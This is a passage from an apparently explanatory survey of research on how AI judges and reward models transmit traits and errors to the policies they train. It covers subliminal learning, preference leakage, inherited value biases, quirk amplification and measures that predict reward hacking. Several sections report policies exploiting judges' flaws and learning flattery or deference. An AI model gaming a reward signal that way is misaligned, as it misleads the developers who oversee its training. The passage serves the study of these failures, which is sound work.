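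The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the mistakes. Larger students copied fewer. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

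Burns and colleagues also added a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. This method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small.

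The researchers' initial tests with different kinds of label error suggest that students do better when the errors are hard to imitate. This fits how judges behave elsewhere. An erratic mistake gives the student no rule to learn, whereas a preference for long answers is a simple rule that explains many labels. Consistent preferences should therefore pass to the student more readily than scattered errors. The researchers did not train a policy against the resulting reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how optimization would affect the remaining errors.

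A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proves bounds consistent with this. The supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit the student's performance, and too much training on weak labels makes the student overfit to them. For one type of training loss, and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree.

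### Traits in unrelated data

A trait can also pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the system prompt. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

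Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model but not when the two had started from different random weights. Their theoretical explanation can be sketched in a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small vector δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. A student that takes a small step towards that output, with step size η, changes its weights by η·JᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

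δ · (η·JᵀJδ) = η · ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

so imitating the teacher on any input, including number lists, never moves the student away from the teacher to a first approximation. A student with other starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the common origin is necessary. They used small Pythia models with 160 million parameters, some sharing their starting weights and some sharing the order of their pretraining data. Control students learned from numbers written by a model with no added preference. The table shows how many students ended with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control, and how far those students had moved relative to their matched controls:

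| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base therefore makes transfer far stronger but is not necessary for it. The difference was smaller in a second model family, OLMo, where transfer was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting weights and the pretraining data differed. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the students' general language ability.

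The common base mattered less when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next word, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. This is probably because the probabilities reveal the trait directly. Even if no animal appears in the text, the teacher gives "bear" a higher probability than usual, and the student learns from that. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal, transfer dropped sharply, and it almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes.

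Number lists can carry the trait simply through how often each number occurs. Replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The trait may also take a simple form inside the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing a single direction from the teacher's internal representation while the teacher wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the effect.

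Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its rank. In a Qwen model, mentions of "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32 but only to 10.3% at rank 512, and they found no transfer when they trained all the weights. Using a different system prompt at test time cut the rank-32 result to 19.9%. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia with all weights trained, so the effect can occur without LoRA, but it is clearly sensitive to the set-up.

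Students also often copy a teacher's trait only partly or imprecisely. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), students took on part of the teacher's preference, and more teacher data could strengthen the transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire related traits along with the teacher's own.

### When the judge supplies only labels or scores

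A judge that trains a policy usually writes none of the text the policy learns from. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether its choices alone can carry a trait. A neutral Qwen2.5 7B wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy, told to love one animal, acted as judge. Each list's score was

Δs = log P(list | judge told to love the animal) − log P(list | neutral judge)

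and the highest- and lowest-scoring lists became the preferred and rejected answers. After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control's, and with the labels reversed it was 7.9 points lower. Fine-tuning on the preferred lists alone raised it by only 0.9 points. The student had written those lists itself, so imitating them taught it little, while DPO learned from the contrast between the two lists. In some cases a second round of writing, judging and training strengthened the preference.

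Subtracting the neutral judge's score isolates the trait, but a real training run wouldn't subtract it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the full score and trained with GRPO. Students with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward for each list was the probability assigned to it by a judge with an animal preference. Each student was paired with another that started from the same weights but trained against a judge that preferred a different animal.

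The preference reached the student in 18 of 46 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. The effects were small. In the largest, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the twins by a factor of about 1.18. Sampled answers shifted in only two combinations, which could be due to chance. The transfer disappeared when the researchers gave both twins the average of the two judges' scores, which they tried in two combinations.

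None of the 46 combinations showed a reliable effect with a judge from another model family, and neither did any of 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges. Those judges' scores did contain the animal preference, but it raised the scores of different lists from those the student's own base model favoured. The base model favoured word lists that shared letters with the animal's name, and number lists with larger or smaller values depending on the animal. The other judges' preferences ranked the lists in ways that correlated with the base model's at no more than 0.12. The transfer of a hidden trait of this kind thus seems to depend on the judge and student associating the same irrelevant features with the trait, which is an accident of their common origin.

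Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to love rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In three of twelve combinations, the student's description of its own manner shifted in the judge's direction, by up to one percentage point. In two combinations, including one of those three, the student's underlying preference moved the opposite way. These results may not apply to ordinary LLM judges, which write a grade instead of reporting a probability.

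### Judges that favour their relatives' students

Larger effects appear when a model learns from a teacher's full answers and a related model then judges it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each set, then asked the three teachers to compare the students' answers. For a student, the leakage is

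(W_own − W_avg) / W_avg

where W_own is its win rate under its own teacher and W_avg is the average of that and its win rate under the other student's teacher. The reported score averages this over both students. If each wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini it was 23.6%, and for Llama and Gemini 16.4%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero. This doesn't prove that those two judges are unbiased, because the score registers only differences between judges, and the two may like the same style. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, Li and colleagues varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

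| Judge's relation to the writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The second row adds a generation of copying, from judge to student to a new student, but the advantage hardly shrank. It grew as the teacher's answers made up more of the training data, with no safe threshold. When the teachers only ranked pairs of answers for DPO, the score fell to 5.2%, so they passed on much more by writing answers than by ranking them.

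Surface habits explain much of this. In a later test with GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. The judges couldn't recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82.4% of the time. The smallest students in each family showed the most leakage, perhaps because they learned repeated features such as format more readily than content.

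These judges only evaluated finished models. But the outputs of a policy fine-tuned on a mixture of sources would probably vary enough in style for training to exploit a judge's preference. The results also matter for choosing a gold standard, because a strong model from the teacher's family may overrate what the teacher's student has learned, much as small judges distilled from a gold standard share its errors.

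### What a reward model keeps from its base

Developers build reward models from existing language models, and training them on human comparisons doesn't erase the biases they inherit. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

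Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Of two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, the one built on Llama ranked "Freedom" highest and the one built on Gemma ranked "Love" highest. The original Llama and Gemma models already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training.

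To see how long the difference lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially, and even then reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. Another team's pair of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

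Christian and colleagues didn't train a policy, but the formula for ideal training shows why a common base could matter. Suppose the judge's score includes c times the log-probability that its base model gives to an answer, and the policy starts from that same base. Then, leaving out the rest of the score,

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + β·c)

If the policy starts out answering "Freedom" twice as often as "Love" and β·c is 1, it ends up answering "Freedom" four times as often as "Love". Training only exaggerates a tendency the policy already had. Kim and Choi saw this in an extreme form, since their reward was a log-probability. When the judge was built from the student's own base model, its scores correlated almost perfectly with the student's probabilities, and training pushed the student towards its most typical outputs.

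### A quirk that comes with better answers

Quirks can also pass from the policy to the judge. Developers often train the judge on comparisons between the policy's own answers, so a quirk that tends to accompany good answers will appear in the winning ones. To test this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't.

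GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and its best- and worst-ranked answers formed a pair. In 41.2% of pairs only the winner mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the loser did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on the best-worst pairs learned to favour the word, scoring the version with "AI" 0.61 points higher on average in similar matched pairs. At β = 2, that bonus alone would raise a quirk's frequency from 19% of answers to about 45%, and the real difference in quality raises it further.

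The researchers then ran several combinations of policy and method, all based on such comparisons:

| Policy | Method | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk tied to quality on "can you" prompts | PPO or DPO | 19% | 100% |
| The same | Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
| Quirk tied to quality on all prompts | Best-of-16 | 45% | 97% |
| Quirk only weakly tied to quality | Best-of-16 | 11% | 33% |
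| Ordinary Qwen3 4B | PPO | 10% | 21% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.2 3B | PPO | 11% | 15% |

When the quirk had no link to quality, its rate didn't rise. In the last two rows, where the final rate comes from the checkpoint with the best answers, the rate rose even though the policies themselves had no such link. This suggests that a reward model can pass on a preference it learned from another policy's answers. Best-of-n selection amplified the quirk about as much as before even when such pairs made up only 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset.

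Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-n still made the word more common, because the answers containing it were better. A common way to audit a judge is to delete the word and check the score, which would have suggested that the word should become rarer. The covariance rule gives the right prediction because it compares the answers the policy actually writes.

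Attempts to remove the quirk also limited quality gains. With two reward models designed to resist exploitation, the quirk appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers under PPO, but the policies beat their starting versions only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the win rate exceeded 90%, but the quirk appeared in every answer. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers suppressed the quirk by the fifth round, though quality also improved more slowly. By then, both answers in most new pairs contained the quirk, so the comparisons no longer favoured it.

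Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the quirk to quality, and they leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. They cite an earlier study by Fulay and colleagues as one sign that it might. In that study, reward models trained to prefer truthful statements also showed a political bias.

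## Which measurements of a judge predict safe transfer

A developer choosing a judge before training usually starts with its accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of ranked answer pairs it orders correctly. Lambert calls this number "a proxy for a proxy", because the judge only approximates the preference data, which only partly captures what people want. Other measurements require the policy's own answers, several judges or the first steps of training.

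### Accuracy on a fixed benchmark

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. They built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold standard. They optimized an 8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model and calculated

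share of possible gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

where J is the average gold score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized against the proxy, and π* the policy optimized against the gold standard itself. If the gold score starts at 2 and reaches 5 with the proxy and 6 with the gold standard, the share is 0.75.

The table shows how this share relates to accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2:

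| | Best-of-n | PPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Linear correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate judge's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row would be 1 if the most accurate judge always produced the best policy, and 0.5 if it always produced the second best. Squaring the linear correlations shows that accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. Judges with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

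Accuracy is probably a worse predictor in practice than in this experiment. The ten judges came from the same base model and differed mainly in random label errors. If the base model or the shared data gave them all a bias toward lists, the gold standard had the same bias, so it couldn't show up as an error. Judges from different developers also differ in their systematic biases, which matter more in training than random errors do.

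Testing the judges on the policy's own answers didn't reliably help. With answers from the starting policy, the rank correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose to 0.65 for PPO, a rise smaller than the stated uncertainty. The quality of the test answers mattered more. The most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. PPO moves the policy further, so the judge has to rank answers better than most of those the policy writes at the start.

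Matching the test subject to the training subject helped only with best-of-n, where accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the gain on mathematics. Under PPO the correlation was 0.15, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO. Rewriting the test prompts also steadily weakened the PPO correlation. Collecting more answers per prompt strengthened the link between accuracy and policy quality, even when the total number of answers or the annotation budget stayed the same.

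*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reported that scores on its benchmark track best-of-n results well, but that a high-scoring reward model could still do badly with PPO if it was built from a different model lineage than the policy.

All such correlations also depend on how researchers evaluate the policy. Lambert notes that preference tuning reliably raises scores on chat benchmarks graded by language models, but that performance in real use doesn't improve proportionally.

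### How far apart the judge puts the policy's answers

Accuracy depends only on the order of a judge's scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the distances between the scores matter as well. Their measure is the reward variance,

Var(r) = average of (r(x, y) − r̄)²

where the average runs over the answers that the policy itself writes to a prompt, and r̄ is their mean score. It is low if the judge gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

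Suppose two judges score four kinds of answer on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Answer | True quality | Careful judge | Rough judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Good | 2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Weak | 0 | −0.02 | −0.20 |

The careful judge ranks all six pairs correctly. The rough judge gets one wrong because it scores weak answers above middling ones. If a policy writes good, middling and weak answers equally often, then by the covariance rule, light training raises its average quality by about β · Cov(r, quality). This gain is 0.013β with the careful judge and 0.27β with the rough one, so the policy improves about 20 times faster with the less accurate judge.

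The result reverses for a stronger policy, whose answers are half excellent and half good. Its gain is 0.245β with the careful judge and 0.0125β with the rough one. The same judge can therefore improve one policy a lot and another hardly at all, and a developer can't learn which case applies from a benchmark that ignores the policy. Multiplying the careful judge's scores by 20 would help the weaker policy, but the optimization pressure would become far too strong once that policy began to write excellent answers.

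Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times longer. It applies to the true reward as well as the judge's score. They also prove that a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks at most 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible answers. With 1,000 possible answers, that is 0.2% of pairs. A judge can score this low and still be useful if it puts one very good answer above all the others and gets every other pair wrong, since training only has to find that answer.

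These proofs assume exact gradients and very small updates. The comparison between judges also assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every answer. But experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

GRPO should weaken the effect, because it divides by the spread of scores within each group. With exact scores, this would make the careful judge the better teacher for the weaker policy too, by about a third. But the division also magnifies noise. If the careful judge's scores varied randomly by about 0.1 from one reading to the next, only about 3% of the variance in its scores for that policy would reflect quality. If the judge rounded its scores to one decimal place, all three kinds of answer would tie and the policy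 would learn nothing from them, which is how Arunkumar and colleagues' outcome-only checker failed. Razin and colleagues state that the practical implications of their theory extend to GRPO.

Reward variance is easy to measure, since it takes only several answers per prompt and no labels. It predicts how fast the policy will change, but not whether the change will be an improvement. For example, a judge that scores answers much too highly for containing compliments will have high reward variance on any policy that sometimes writes them.

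### Disagreement among judges

A developer without an answer key can also compare several judges. Suppose judge k's score for an answer is

r_k = q + b + e_k

where q is the true quality, b is an error that all the judges share, and e_k is an error of that judge alone. The difference between two judges' scores is e₁ − e₂, which contains neither q nor b. Disagreement can therefore reveal individual errors but never shared ones. Averaging has the same limit. With K judges whose individual errors are independent, the variance of the average individual error falls to 1/K of its original size, while b stays as large as before.

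Lambert describes an early use of this idea at Anthropic, where researchers split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and scored it with both. If the score from the model used in training keeps rising while the other levels off, the policy is probably exploiting something peculiar to one half of the data. But if the raters preferred flattery, both halves contain that preference, so both scores rise.

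In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested groups of reward models, called ensembles, as the training reward. One version gave each answer the lowest score any member gave it. Another averaged the members' scores and subtracted a penalty that grew with their disagreement. Both reduced overoptimization in a set-up like the one Gao and colleagues had introduced.

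For example, suppose five judges all give an honest answer a 6. A trick fools only the fifth judge, so it gets four 4s and a 10. Training against the fifth judge alone would favour the trick. Averaging the five scores gives the trick 5.2 and taking the lowest gives it 4, so either rule favours the honest answer. If another trick gets a 9 from all five judges, both rules favour the trick, and a penalty for disagreement doesn't lower its score because the judges agree.

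Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported this second situation the same year in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

Newer results on LLM judges are less encouraging. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent judges, and in Zhou's experiment, training against a panel of three gave worse results than training against one. Strong disagreement among judges over a type of answer is a good reason to inspect that type before training, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is safe to reward.

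### Measuring how training changes a trait

The measurements so far describe the judge or its scores. Developers also need to measure unwanted traits directly, because even a perfectly accurate judge can spread such a trait if the policy's better answers happen to contain more of it.

Apollo Research introduced a method for measuring training pressures called Trait Selection Decomposition. It was published on December 3, 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and was tested on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Arguments about which pressures produce misaligned traits have mostly been qualitative, and the method is meant to make them testable. Developers could also use it to find which part of the training to change, whereas a rising trait rate shows only that something is wrong.

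Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, published a separate account in November. They give every answer a trait score s and define a weight ω as the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait score then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω · Δs)

where both terms run over the answers of the policy before the update. The first term, called selection, measures whether answers with more of the trait became more likely. The second, called transmission, covers changes in the trait score of the same answer. It is zero for any trait that can be read from the text, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the policy wrote it. It can matter for traits read from a model's internal activity, so in those experiments they froze the layers from which they took the reading.

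Suppose 10% of answers contain a compliment, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average. The selection term is 0.1 × (1.2 − 1), or 0.02, so the share rises to 12%. Replacing ω with e^(β·r)/Z, the weight that ideal training would give each answer, turns the selection term back into the covariance rule.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included a hint, another person's suggested answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. If a model can solve 40% of the problems alone, always copying the hint would raise its accuracy to 90% in the 90% run and lower it to 10% in the 10% run. Deference to the hint can therefore correlate positively or negatively with reward, even though it is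 not directly rewarded.

To test for deference, they used 512 separate questions, each with two wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other wrong answer. Over 100 updates, with three runs per condition, the changes calculated from the equation closely matched those measured on fresh answers.

That match is less impressive than a successful forecast, because computing ω requires the policy after the update. The equation is an identity, so the experiment mainly shows that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate its terms. This makes the equation useful for monitoring a run in progress. To predict the outcome, a developer has to replace ω with something else, such as the reward. In these experiments, a trait's early correlation with the reward indicated the direction of its later change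 but not the size.

### The predictors compared

The measures in the table predict different things, including final quality, speed, which flaw the policy exploits first, and whether a trait increases or decreases, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Most have had only one main test, usually with a single small policy.

| Measure | What it needs | Where tested | Success | Known failure |
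|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Ranked answer pairs | Wen and colleagues: ten 8B reward models, one 8B policy | Rank correlation with policy quality of 0.75 for best-of-n, 0.61 for PPO | Judges with similar accuracy can produce very different policies |
| Reward variance | Several scored answers per prompt from the starting policy, no labels | Razin and colleagues: theory, and models up to 8B | Low variance means slow learning | Can't distinguish a useful preference from a harmful one |
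| Disagreement among judges | Several judges with different errors | Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues: reward model ensembles | Using it in the reward reduced overoptimization | Misses every error the judges share |
| Exposure | Named kinds of bad answer, how often the policy writes each, and how often the judge accepts it | Lyu and colleagues: 1.5B policy, seven judges, mathematics | Identified the first flaw exploited in all 12 main runs with exploitation and all six two-flaw runs | Misses later takeovers; high exposure did no harm on easy problems |
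| Selection error with sign | Exact rewards for a set of test answers that includes likely exploits | Arunkumar and colleagues: 4B policy, access rules | At equal error and signal, optimistic checkers did more damage | The size of the damage didn't replicate |
| Judge AUC | An answer key for the policy's own answers | Haosen Wang: 12 pairings, grade-school mathematics | Rank correlation of −0.69 with depth of hacking; ordered three new judges correctly | AUCs of 0.842 and 0.829 went with depths of 0.67 and 0.85 |
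| Agreement with a gold standard | A stronger judge's scores on fixed answers | Liu and colleagues: judges of 1.7B to 14B, three policies | Poor at separating judges that had all been fine-tuned | The policy exploited the judge with the highest agreement; errors of the gold standard stay hidden |
| Covariance of a trait with a change in reward | Answers from the current policy, scored by the old and new judge | Wang, Zhang and colleagues: 1.7B policies, edited reward models | Right direction in all 20 consistent forecasts | Two edits that led to runaway length fell outside the forecast |
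| Early correlation of a trait with reward | A way to score the trait, and answers from early in training | Soubki and colleagues: small models rewarded for correct answers | Indicated the direction of change | Didn't indicate the size; not tested with a judge as the reward |
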